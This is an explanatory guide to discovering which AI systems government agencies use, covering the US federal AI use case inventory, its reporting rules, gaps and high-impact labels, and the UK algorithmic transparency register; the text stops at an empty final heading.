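# Discovering which AI systems government agencies are actually running

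## What it means for an agency to run an AI system, and how one can go unreported

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score patients' health risks, answer questions from the public, look for fraud in loan programs and count seabirds in drone photographs. In the United States, a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require federal agencies to publish a yearly list of such uses, called an AI inventory. Each entry is an AI use case, meaning one purpose for which an agency uses AI. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 use cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Some other governments keep registers, which are public lists that cover many public bodies and have a set form for each entry.

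These lists leave out some systems, which have to be found through contracts and similar paperwork, public records requests (legal demands for government documents), leaks, questions from legislators, and audits.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, is a good example of how gaps in AI reporting come to light. SBA published no AI inventory until March 2026. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *AI in Small Business Contracting* that SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to screen pandemic loans for fraud, yet believed through 2023 that it had no AI to report. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill to make SBA report its AI use every year. In September SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the inventory left out a pilot project with the data-analysis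 company Palantir, also to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the $300,000 deal had been in federal contracting documents since January.

Auditors and legislators look for agencies' AI systems to check whether the agencies obey the law and control their risks. Journalists look because the public has seldom heard of these systems. A litigant whom an agency has refused a loan may need to show that a computer's score played a part before a court can consider whether the score was fair. Agencies have to search as well, because officials cannot test or switch off a system they don't know about. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, and to stop using it if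 they cannot meet the memo's minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

### Models, products, use cases and contracts

People who ask what AI an agency runs may mean its models, products, use cases or contracts. OMB defines a model as a component that turns inputs into outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning methods. A product is the software staff use, such as a chat window or a case-management program, and it combines one or more models with a good deal of ordinary code. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. A contract is an agreement to pay a supplier, and it may cover several products or mention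 none by name.

Suppose a benefits agency signs one contract with a reseller for one chatbot. The chatbot's maker sends short questions to a small, cheap model and long ones to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), which it rents from another company. The press office uses the chatbot to draft announcements, the personnel office uses it to search the staff manual, and the claims office uses it to read medical files and suggest which claims to refuse.

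The agency now has one contract, one product, two models and three use cases. If the claims office starts using the same chatbot to translate applicants' letters, the agency will have four use cases but still one contract. If the press and personnel offices had both used it to draft documents, OMB's rules would have let the agency report that shared use once.

The detailed part of the inventory could be even shorter. OMB lists 20 common uses, including drafting documents and searching for agency information, that agencies may report collectively by certifying that they exist. Only the claims work would then need its own entry, because high-impact uses never qualify for collective reporting. Counting detailed entries would give one use case, while counting offices would give three. Neither count would show that there are two models, because the 2025 form has a field for the vendor's name but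 not the model's. The frontier model in this example is an embedded model, meaning that it reaches the agency inside another company's product, often under that company's name.

So the unit has to match the question. Whether an agency depends on a particular company's model is a question about models, which a list of use cases may not answer. A contract database may not show whether software influences who gets a benefit, because that is a question about use cases.

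### What the law counts as AI

US agencies must apply the definition in section 238(g) of the 2019 defense authorization act, one of the yearly laws in which Congress sets military policy. A system that fits any one of five descriptions is AI:

1. It performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or it learns from experience and improves when it receives data.
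2. It solves tasks, in software, hardware or some other form, that require "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action".
3. It is "designed to think or act like a human"; the examples in the text are cognitive architectures and neural networks.
4. It is a set of techniques, machine learning among them, "designed to approximate a cognitive task".
5. It is "designed to act rationally", like a software agent or robot that perceives, plans, reasons and acts to achieve goals.

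Congress wrote this definition for the Defense Department. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definition's breadth let one senior official oversee very different projects and supported funding requests for all of them. That breadth is much less useful to a civil servant deciding whether a particular program belongs on a list. Adams and colleagues point out that the text sets no threshold for "significant" oversight, or for how closely a technique must approximate a cognitive task. They think the fourth description could arguably cover basic statistical models and rule-based software. Congress nevertheless reused the definition in later laws on AI in government, and OMB applies it to the inventories.

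OMB added four notes to guide agencies. Machine learning and generative AI count as AI, but software that only follows rules written by people does not. A system can count no matter how simple it is and whether or not a human oversees it.

The note on simplicity is probably the easiest to overlook. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs score that sorts patients by health risk. The score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weighs facts about a person to estimate a probability. It counts as AI for the inventory, though plenty of people who work with such scores would call them statistics.

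The distinction between written rules and learned models also makes AI systems hard to identify. Suppose two fraud checks put the same red flag on a loan officer's screen. One flags every application above a certain sum from a firm less than a year old, because a manager wrote that rule. The other flags applications that resemble past frauds, using weights that a computer fitted to old cases. Only the second counts as AI under OMB's notes, but the loan officer, who may well be the person answering the agency's survey, cannot see the difference.

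Parts of the government also define AI differently. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 has a different definition, centered on machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. GAO's glossary classes expert systems as early AI programs, although they follow rules that people programmed and do not learn. A careful auditor and a careful agency could therefore disagree about whether the same software is AI.

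### From planned to retired

OMB's reporting guidance divides AI use cases into four stages. A use case is in pre-deployment while the agency develops or acquires it, and in pilot while it runs as a limited test. It is deployed once it is in operation, and retired if it was in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped. Some tallies also include uses that an agency only plans, so their totals can be much higher than the number of systems running. GAO's 2023 review of 23 civilian agencies found 1,241 current and planned use cases, of which only about 200 were in use, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds*.

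In the ordinary sense, a system is deployed when people use it for the agency's work. OMB's wording is looser and covers use cases that are "actively authorized or utilized", so a tool that is authorized but that nobody uses would seem to qualify. All seven entries in SBA's first inventory had operational dates in 2025, yet officials told GAO that the projects were in early development and had no end users.

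The definition of "retired" also excludes tools that an agency adopts and drops between inventories. A tool adopted in February and dropped in October was in no earlier inventory, so under a literal reading of the guidance, no stage fits it.

Timing may also explain part of the Palantir omission, since a yearly inventory can easily miss a quick change. SBA signed the deal in January 2026, and the inventory it posted in March was for 2025. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year but mostly does not require it. By July, SBA (2026) was announcing a new phase in which it was deploying Palantir's software and formalizing the pilot.

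### Coverage and accuracy

A list of AI systems can have poor coverage, poor accuracy or both. Coverage is the share of the systems in use that the list includes. Accuracy is whether the listed systems are in fact AI, are at the stated stage and are described correctly.

Suppose an agency has 40 deployed AI use cases and an inventory of 30 entries, all marked as deployed. Of those entries, 24 are correct, four describe tools the agency has dropped, and two are not AI. The inventory is therefore 80% accurate (24 of 30) but covers only 60% of the deployed use cases (24 of 40). Anyone with access to the agency could work out the accuracy by checking each entry, but that would not reveal the 16 missing use cases. An outsider would not know that the true total is 40.

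Reviews of inventories mostly measure the accuracy of the entries. For its 2023 review, GAO worked from the inventories that agencies had compiled and recommended that 15 agencies correct theirs. It found blank fields, duplicates, wrong data and two entries that were not AI. The review is solid evidence about what the inventories listed, but much weaker evidence about what they omitted. The SBA loan-screening tool was missing from the inventory, and GAO could establish this only because it already knew about the tool from its own work on pandemic loans.

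### Four ways to stay off the list

Some systems are missing because the law exempts them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file these inventories. Other agencies may leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They may also leave out AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims at a tool for the agency's own use or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. An agency may also report a use case to OMB but remove it from the public copy, on grounds that include the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the main US public records law. It is not allowed to do this to hide inefficiency or violations of the law, or to avoid embarrassment. Because the grounds overlap, a records request for a withheld entry is likely to fail too. Legislators and auditors with a right to see restricted material have a better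 chance.

Other systems are missing because nobody recognizes them as AI, or because the people who know the definition never hear of them. The loan-screening tool was missed because nobody asked the right offices. SBA officials told GAO that they had not canvassed for AI beyond the office of the chief information officer. The best remedy is to audit every office by asking what its software does, without mentioning AI. Outsiders can do something similar by searching documents for words such as "risk score", "prediction" or "matching".

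Embedded AI is harder to find, and the inventory and purchasing rules treat it differently. For inventories, OMB counts AI inside other systems, and its list of common uses includes "AI-assisted tools in word processors." For purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) exempts a product if it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI, as an ordinary word processor does. A contracting officer can therefore be right to ignore a product that the inventory team should record. The purchasing rules also exclude AI that a contractor chooses to use. OMB expected this to become more common and let agencies decide when to require disclosure. Contracts and security approvals (formal permissions for a system to run on government networks) are the best leads for finding embedded AI, because they often name the outer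 product, and the vendor's documentation may then name the model. They are less useful when a vendor adds an AI feature to a product that the agency bought years ago.

Someone may also choose not to report a system, though this is difficult to prove. In 2024 SBA had an internal list of 21 use cases and a notice on its website that an inventory would be public by December, but it published none. When GAO asked why, officials had no documents about the decision, and the staff responsible had left, so the omission could have been deliberate or the result of neglect. An agency can also report less by disputing a label. The inspector general believed that the Palantir pilot was high-impact because the model could flag loans as fraudulent, but SBA managers disagreed. Records may not settle such matters, because under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal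 Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The strongest methods for uncovering a deliberate omission are leaks and protected disclosures (reports of wrongdoing by insiders whom the law shields from retaliation), followed by subpoenas.

| Why the system is missing | Strongest method | Where that method struggles |
|---|---|---|
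| The law exempts it | Questions from legislators and audits with access to restricted material | The answers may stay secret |
| Nobody recognizes it as AI | An audit of every office, by function | Slow, and few people can order one |
| It sits inside another product | Contracts and security approvals, then vendor documents | Features that arrive after the purchase |
| Someone chooses not to report it | Leaks, protected disclosures, subpoenas | Nobody can schedule a leak |

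A searcher seldom knows at first which of the four applies, so it makes sense to begin with the sources that are easiest to check. The agency's own inventory comes first, then contract records, privacy assessments (documents on how a system handles personal data) and whatever the agency has published about security approvals. These supply names of products and offices, and a records request that gives a name is much harder to refuse or ignore than one for "all AI systems". Requests take time, so it is worth sending them before approaching a legislator or an inspector general, who will want something specific to ask about. Leaks are unpredictable, like the leaked emails that made public Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for immigration officers. If the system probably belongs to a military or intelligence body, the inventory will be blank and the records request will probably meet an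 exemption, so contract notices and a sympathetic member of an oversight committee are better places to start.

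## How to read the US federal AI inventory

Most US agencies post their AI inventories on their own websites, at the site's address followed by "/ai". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into one government-wide file on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rules for what belongs on a list change from year to year, and agencies sometimes edit their lists months after posting them. Readers who overlook these changes can draw false conclusions, such as the widely reported claim that federal AI use doubled in 2025.

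### The legal basis and its expiry date

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, required agencies to list their uses of AI (section 5). Two years later, Congress wrote this requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), section 7225 of the Act requires OMB to have each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses and share it with other agencies. Agencies must also publish the inventory, as far as rules on privacy, law enforcement and national security allow.

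Section 7225 runs for five years from February 2023, so the statutory duty lapses around February 2028. If OMB keeps to its latest timetable of publication in late January, the 2027 inventory would appear a few weeks before the duty lapses and would be the last one the Act requires. The inventory would then depend on the executive order and OMB's memos, which a president can withdraw without Congress's approval. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and in April OMB replaced the memo that agencies had followed for the 2024 inventory.

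The replacement, memorandum M-25-21, introduced the "high-impact" label. It requires every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to inventory its AI use cases at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. OMB set no end date for this requirement. Unlike the 2020 order, the memo covers independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not cover GAO, the Federal Election Commission or government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, because federal law excludes them from its definition of "agency".

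OMB also issues detailed instructions for each year's list. It posted the 2024 instructions that August as *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). Agencies received the 2025 instructions that June, but the public did not. FedScoop obtained a copy and reported on it in *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. A 43-day government shutdown then pushed the deadlines back to December 22, 2025 for sending lists to OMB and January 28, 2026 for posting them. OMB's GitHub page for the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* now links to a folder of instructions.

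Agencies may have 2026 instructions before anyone outside government sees them. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that tabulates OMB's data, still used the 2025 edition when it was last rebuilt on August 20, 2026. Readers can check for a newer edition on OMB's GitHub account and on the "/ai" pages of several agencies. Agencies' own lists come out before OMB's government-wide file. In the last cycle, the Office of Personnel Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posted theirs in January, and OMB's file came out in April.

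### From program office to public file

In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using a tool that scores job applicants' resumes with OpenAI's GPT-4. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) described the tool's entry in the DHS inventory, which illustrates how the rules apply.

An agency first decides whether a use case needs its own entry or belongs on the collective list. Half of the 20 common uses on that list are office work: scheduling meetings, logging time, transcribing or summarizing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, improving text, summarizing long reports, charting data, using AI tools in word processors and searching for agency information. Communications staff may use AI to edit images and video or to manage social media posts, and IT staff may use it to write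 code, run security controls or sort internal help-desk tickets. The rest are planning travel routes, booking travel, curating news, cataloging items in a storage room with image recognition and unlocking phones with facial recognition.

Agencies need only certify these uses, but some publish more. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a separate spreadsheet with estimated license counts for each category. Agencies call this list "consolidated use cases", which is easy to confuse with the "consolidated inventory", OMB's name for its government-wide file. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) offers individual and consolidated files side by side, and a searcher needs both.

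The collective list is important for finding frontier models because a chatbot that staff use only to draft and summarize can be missing from the individual entries. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). Using the collective list is optional, so two agencies with identical tools can report different totals. ICE, for example, gave a Palantir coding assistant its own entry even though writing code is one of the 20 common uses.

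ICE could not have put the resume tool on the collective list, because OMB presumes that screening job applicants is a high-impact use. Each agency's chief AI officer, who is responsible for the inventory, keeps the list, and the agency submits it through an online form. OMB tells agencies to include a use case when they are unsure.

The inventory excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Although the Defense Department does not have to list its use cases, the memo separately requires agencies to publish summaries of certain high-impact decisions, and it exempts only the intelligence agencies from that duty. Outside its national security systems, the Defense Department should therefore be publishing some of the same information in those summaries, and a searcher can ask for it.

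Agencies also indicate on the form whether to withhold the use case from the public, for example under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must remove those and publish the rest. OMB forbids agencies to withhold a use case to avoid embarrassment, to hide wrongdoing or an administrative error, or because the public never deals with the system.

AI Analytics counted 24 entries in the 2025 file that agencies had declined to detail, 15 of them from NASA. OMB built the file from what agencies had posted, so it would omit any use case that an agency removed completely, and the total number withheld is unknown.

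Waiver counts can reveal some of the fully withheld cases. A chief AI officer may waive a safety practice for a high-impact use case after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. If the use case is secret, the agency must still include it in a published count. If an agency reports five use cases with waivers but describes only three, the other two are probably high-impact systems missing from the public list.

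DHS published the resume tool's entry on January 28, with the high-impact label. The tool was already in use, but the entry listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as unfinished. By July DHS had marked the tool as retired.

### The fields that help a searcher

The form has no field for the model's name, so the public knows that the resume tool used GPT-4 only because DHS mentioned it in the entry. Searches for a model should therefore cover every free-text field, including the name of the use case, and use product names as search terms. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found 102 use cases that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude.

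The vendor field is the best lead to a contract, but it is often empty. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that most entries gave no information about how the agency had obtained or built the system. Of the more than 1,600 that did, about 63% involved a contractor. Finding no entries that name a vendor is therefore weak evidence that the agency doesn't use that vendor.

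Two other fields point to documents outside the inventory. One shows whether the use case has a security approval and gives the name of the approved system, which may differ from that of the use case. The other links to the privacy assessment, if the agency has published one. If the agency reports that the system handles personal data but gives no link, it is worth asking whether an assessment exists.

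The date field is hard to interpret because agencies use it both for the day a use case became operational and for the day a pilot started. FLIR 280 HD, a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water, was listed as a pilot with a date of September 2024. That could mean that the pilot label was outdated or that the pilot had been running since then. The date is meaningful only alongside the stage, and preferably also the stage listed in an earlier version of the inventory.

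The inventory's descriptions seldom resolve questions about a system. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) found that they were typically one sentence and rarely more than a paragraph. For example, the Bureau of Prisons lists a system to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct". Prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades, and a reader cannot tell from the entry how much the new system would change.

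### What the 2025 totals count

The 2025 file contains 3,611 individual use cases, of which 445 are high-impact. Many of the 3,611 are not in use. AI Analytics counted 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, and could not classify the stage of the remaining 338.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that 1,818 use cases were deployed or in pilot, while AI Analytics' figures give 1,480, or 338 fewer. The Forum's number equals the total minus the pre-deployment and retired entries, so it seems to count all 338 unclassified entries as running. If the agencies' own classifications are accurate, between 1,040 and 1,378 use cases were deployed (29% to 38% of the total), depending on how many of the unclassified ones were.

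The number of agencies also varies by source. Government Executive reported that 56 agencies made submissions, while Brookings and AI Analytics both found 41 with individual entries. The other 15 probably sent OMB only a collective list or a statement that they use no AI, since an agency without AI must notify OMB and post a notice. This is an inference from the rules, as OMB does not appear to have explained the difference.

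The 2024 file also had 41 agencies, but Brookings found that nine agencies reported use cases for the first time in 2025. At most 32 of the 2025 agencies can therefore have been in the 2024 file, so at least nine of the agencies in the 2024 file were missing in 2025.

#### Did federal AI use double?

Government Executive and Global Government Forum both reported that the inventory grew 105% from 2024 to 2025, while Brookings reported 69%. They used the same 2025 total but different 2024 totals, because OMB updated its page as late lists arrived. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies in the copy dated December 17, 2024, and 2,133 from 41 agencies by January 23, 2025.

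Four agencies are on the January list but not the December one: Justice with 240 use cases, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Their combined 376 use cases equal the difference between the two totals. The number of use cases that agencies flagged as affecting rights or safety, the category that preceded the high-impact label, rose from 227 to 351 between the two lists. Justice accounts for the entire increase of 124.

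The 105% growth figure compares a 2025 total that includes the Justice Department's 314 use cases with a 2024 total that includes none from Justice. The correct 2024 base is 2,133, which makes the growth 69%.

Even 69% overstates the growth in agencies' AI use, because some of the increase came from a change in what they reported. NASA went from 18 entries to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much, and that the new list included research uses NASA had not reported before. But NASA had reported 390 use cases for fiscal year 2022, according to GAO, so much of its 2025 increase may only reflect a return to an older way of counting.

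| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2024 copy as the base | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| January 2025 copy as the base | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| January copy, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| January copy, without NASA or Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

The last row is more speculative because it leaves out the Energy Department, whose count rose from 79 use cases to 340. FedScoop noted that an earlier jump, in 2023, followed a clarification of what counts as research, and that Energy's total fell again the next year. But Energy may have expanded its use of AI in 2025, so 40% is better read as a cautious estimate of growth than as a corrected one. Growth at the remaining agencies will still come partly from better reporting and partly from new tools, and the totals don't show how much comes from each.

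Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. GAO counted 1,241 use cases for fiscal 2022, but OMB's combined list for 2023 had only 710, as FedScoop (2024) reported. Commerce had 285 use cases in GAO's count and 57 in the 2024 file, while Justice went from 4 to 240. I doubt that Commerce abandoned four fifths of its AI in two years, so I would not treat these numbers as a trend.

### Who decides that a system is high-impact

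OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country, diagnosing patients, detecting fraud in government services and screening job applicants. High-impact systems need testing, monitoring, an impact assessment and a way for the people they affect to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements.

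To overturn the presumption that a use is high-impact, an agency official writes to the chief AI officer explaining why it does not meet the definition, usually because the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for any decision. The chief AI officer must show this document to OMB on request. The memo also requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, or to state that they have made none. The use case stays in the inventory as "presumed high-impact but determined not", and the high-impact requirements no longer apply to it.

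In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active use cases as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. That last group, which DHS released from the requirements, made up nearly half of the 97 use cases that were either high-impact or presumed to be. Across the government, the April file had 110 entries marked as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

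One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and rap sheets for ICE's deportation officers. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. This reading of the definition is plausible, since cleaning up addresses is clerical work and OMB's memo accepts that AI can be part of a high-stakes process without being high-impact. But officers may act on those addresses, and a wrong one could send them to the wrong home. The disagreement is over whether a tool that influences a decision without making it should be exempt from the safeguards.

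Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether something is a principal basis, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier. Her question is closer to the 2024 test, which covered AI that agencies used to "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years. Of the matched use cases that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 (about 15%) were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency's reason was the "principal basis" test. Another eight use cases gained the label for the first time. These figures exclude the many use cases that Brookings could not match.

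Agencies also apply the high-impact label very differently. Veterans Affairs gives it to 215 of its 367 use cases, while the Department of Health and Human Services gives it to two of 447. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all. Schneier on Security pointed to a system Veterans Affairs is developing to assess the suicide risk of callers to its crisis line. The department had not labeled it high-impact, although assessing patients' risk is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The label alone can miss risky systems, so a search for the riskiest ones should also include the 110 presumed entries.

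A text search for "high-impact" in the file's designation column also picks up those entries, giving a count of at least 555 instead of the correct 445.

### Comparing two versions

An agency may edit its inventory at any time, and the edits are often more informative than the list itself. To compare two versions:

1. Save both files, and record the date on the agency's page and the date of download.
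2. Match entries by use case ID if both versions have one. Agencies may delete the IDs from public copies, and OMB's 2023 and 2024 government-wide files left them out, so it is often necessary to match by bureau and name instead. Check the leftovers by hand, because a new name can make an old tool look like a new one.
3. Sort the entries into added, missing and matched. For a missing entry, check whether the agency marked it as retired first.
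4. For matched entries, compare the stage, the high-impact label, the start date, the vendor and every safeguard field.
5. For each unexplained change, ask the agency for the document that should lie behind it.

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had changed an identity tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously entered. DHS also downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications, but it justified that change by describing the database as an advanced search tool. The unexplained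 change is the one to pursue, because OMB's memo requires a written determination, which a searcher can request by name.

ICE moved a license plate reader, License Plate Capture and Analysis, from deployed back to pilot, although DHS gave its operational date as September 2025. ICE also deleted all the safeguard fields, which had read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from the high-impact requirements, so the new label removed the obligation to finish that work. ICE may have cut back its use of the tool or only changed the label. OMB's memo allows the exemption only for pilots of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has certified, and the agency must track the certification. That certification, if it exists, would help show whether ICE cut back its use.

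A third change concerned a translation tool for immigration interviews, which ICE built with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In January DHS listed the tool as in pre-deployment, with no start date, but in July it listed the tool as deployed since June 2025. The public therefore learned about a year late that a high-impact tool was in use. The date may mark the start of a pilot, but then the January entry should have read "pilot", so one of the two versions must be wrong. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, criticized the delay but praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them.

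The Transportation Security Administration's AskTSA assistant, which had sorted and summarized customers' questions since December 2024, disappeared from the inventory without explanation. OMB lets agencies remove entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, but a tool that has stopped running should be listed as retired. AskTSA also doesn't fit neatly on the collective list, because the help-desk category there covers only internal requests. The omission may be a clerical mistake.

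Some changes were improvements. DHS reclassified a TSA screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. It also marked four use cases as retired, including the resume tool and Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to estimate whether people in immigration proceedings would abscond.

The strongest reason to keep copies of each inventory is that an agency has to list a retired use case in only one further inventory and may then drop it. A search of the 2027 file could therefore find no sign that ICE ever scored immigrants or job applicants with AI. Some agencies keep old inventories online, including HHS (back to fiscal 2022) and DHS, but they can take them down.

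Files on the same page can have different dates. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) gives February 10 as the first release of the agency's 2025 list, but the CSV file is dated April 7 and the spreadsheet May 4, so the two may not match. It is safest to download both, along with the collective list and any page of waivers and determinations, and to download them all again in the weeks around each OMB deadline. Several agencies edited their lists around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed high-impact labels.

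## AI registers in other governments

US agencies list nearly everything they do with AI and sort the entries by impact. UK departments describe only the tools that affect the public, but at much greater length. Each Australian agency writes a single statement about all its AI. A system's absence from these records therefore means something different in each country. A tool may be missing from the UK register because it doesn't affect the public, while an Australian agency can follow every rule without naming most of its systems.

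### Which tools need a record in the UK

The British register is built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a form on which a public body explains what an algorithmic tool does, how it works and how staff oversee it. The government published the form in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government on 6 February 2024. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the register. Its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (May 2025) reports 59 completed forms, or records, with 53 added in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years.

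The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules ten months after the mandate. The rules apply to every government department, and to arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, if those bodies serve the public or routinely deal with it, as HM Land Registry and the prison service do. Local councils and police forces may file records but don't have to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a request for all the submissions it had from police forces listed two. The lack of a record for police face recognition therefore doesn't show that forces aren't using it.

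The form covers any "algorithmic tool", a term that includes statistical models as well as AI, and one tool may contain several models. A tool needs a record if it meets either of two tests:

1. It has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect.
2. It interacts directly with the general public.

A tool meets the low bar for "significant influence" if it meaningfully assists a decision, for instance by scoring or triaging cases that an official then decides. "Public effect" covers material, legal or economic effects on people or organizations, and effects on their rights or their eligibility for a program.

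The US high-impact label applies only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. DHS relied on that wording when it exempted its address tool, ELITE, from the safeguards. The argument would be harder to make in Britain, where helping with the decision is enough. It could still work, because the British policy's examples of tools that need no record include an algorithm that decides whether two records describe the same person, if the purpose is to clean up a database.

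In Britain, whether a tool needs a record depends on how a public body uses it. Software that transcribes handwriting needs no record when archivists use it on old documents, but it may need one when a department uses it on application forms, because people with unusual handwriting could then be refused more often. A chatbot needs a record if it serves the public on a website, but not if it answers staff questions about IT.

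The register's most important limit for anyone looking for frontier models is that its policy excludes "ad-hoc usage of large language models", such as civil servants using Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarize meetings. A department could give every official a chatbot and correctly publish nothing. It would have to publish if officials began using the chatbot to summarize the public's replies to a consultation, which the policy expressly includes. The product and contract would be the same, so the department's technology team might never hear that the use had changed.

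The British duty to record a tool starts later in the tool's life than the American one. A tool needs a record only once it is in a pilot or in full use, though bodies may add earlier projects. Planned systems, which make up about 41% of the US file for 2025, should therefore be rare in the British register. When a British body retires a tool, it must update the published record to show that, while a US agency may drop the entry after one more inventory.

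### What a department may withhold

Departments decide what to withhold by imagining a complete internal version of the record and asking how they would answer a request for it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. If a department would release everything, it publishes everything. If it would black out some details, it removes those or describes them more vaguely. If it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes no record. Under the policy, such refusals are expected to be rare.

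The UK Ministry of Defence was among the 17 departments in the first phase of the rollout, whereas the US Defense Department files no inventory. The UK policy excludes bodies that the country's Freedom of Information Act does not cover, including the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

The second concerns suppliers. The policy tells departments to apply the exemption for commercial secrets sparingly, and to warn bidders in advance that a record will follow. It also recommends that a department mark a withheld field as exempt and give the reason. A field marked "EXEMPT" is thus a better lead than a vague one, because the department has committed itself to a ground that a requester can challenge. (The policy gives the commercial exemption as section 23 in one place and section 43 in another. Section 43 is the right one.)

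Nobody outside government can count the tools that departments withhold entirely, because the policy does not require a published total. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that each department decides for itself what to withhold, using DSIT's guidance.

### Money as the means of enforcement

The duty to publish comes from government policy, not statute. In answer to a parliamentary question, a DSIT minister said the government enforces it by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they receive funding for a tool within the scope of the ATRS (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*).

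That gives the finance process some force, but at an early stage, when the team can only promise a record for a tool it has not yet built. Someone has to check later that the team published it. The control also depends on a request for money, which might not be needed for a tool that predates the rule or for an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already pays for. The standing instruction to departments, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, is weaker still, because a department can satisfy it by showing how it plans to publish.

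Murray also said that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government. DSIT can therefore chase the records it knows are missing, but it has no complete list to check the register against.

### How many records there are, and how many are missing

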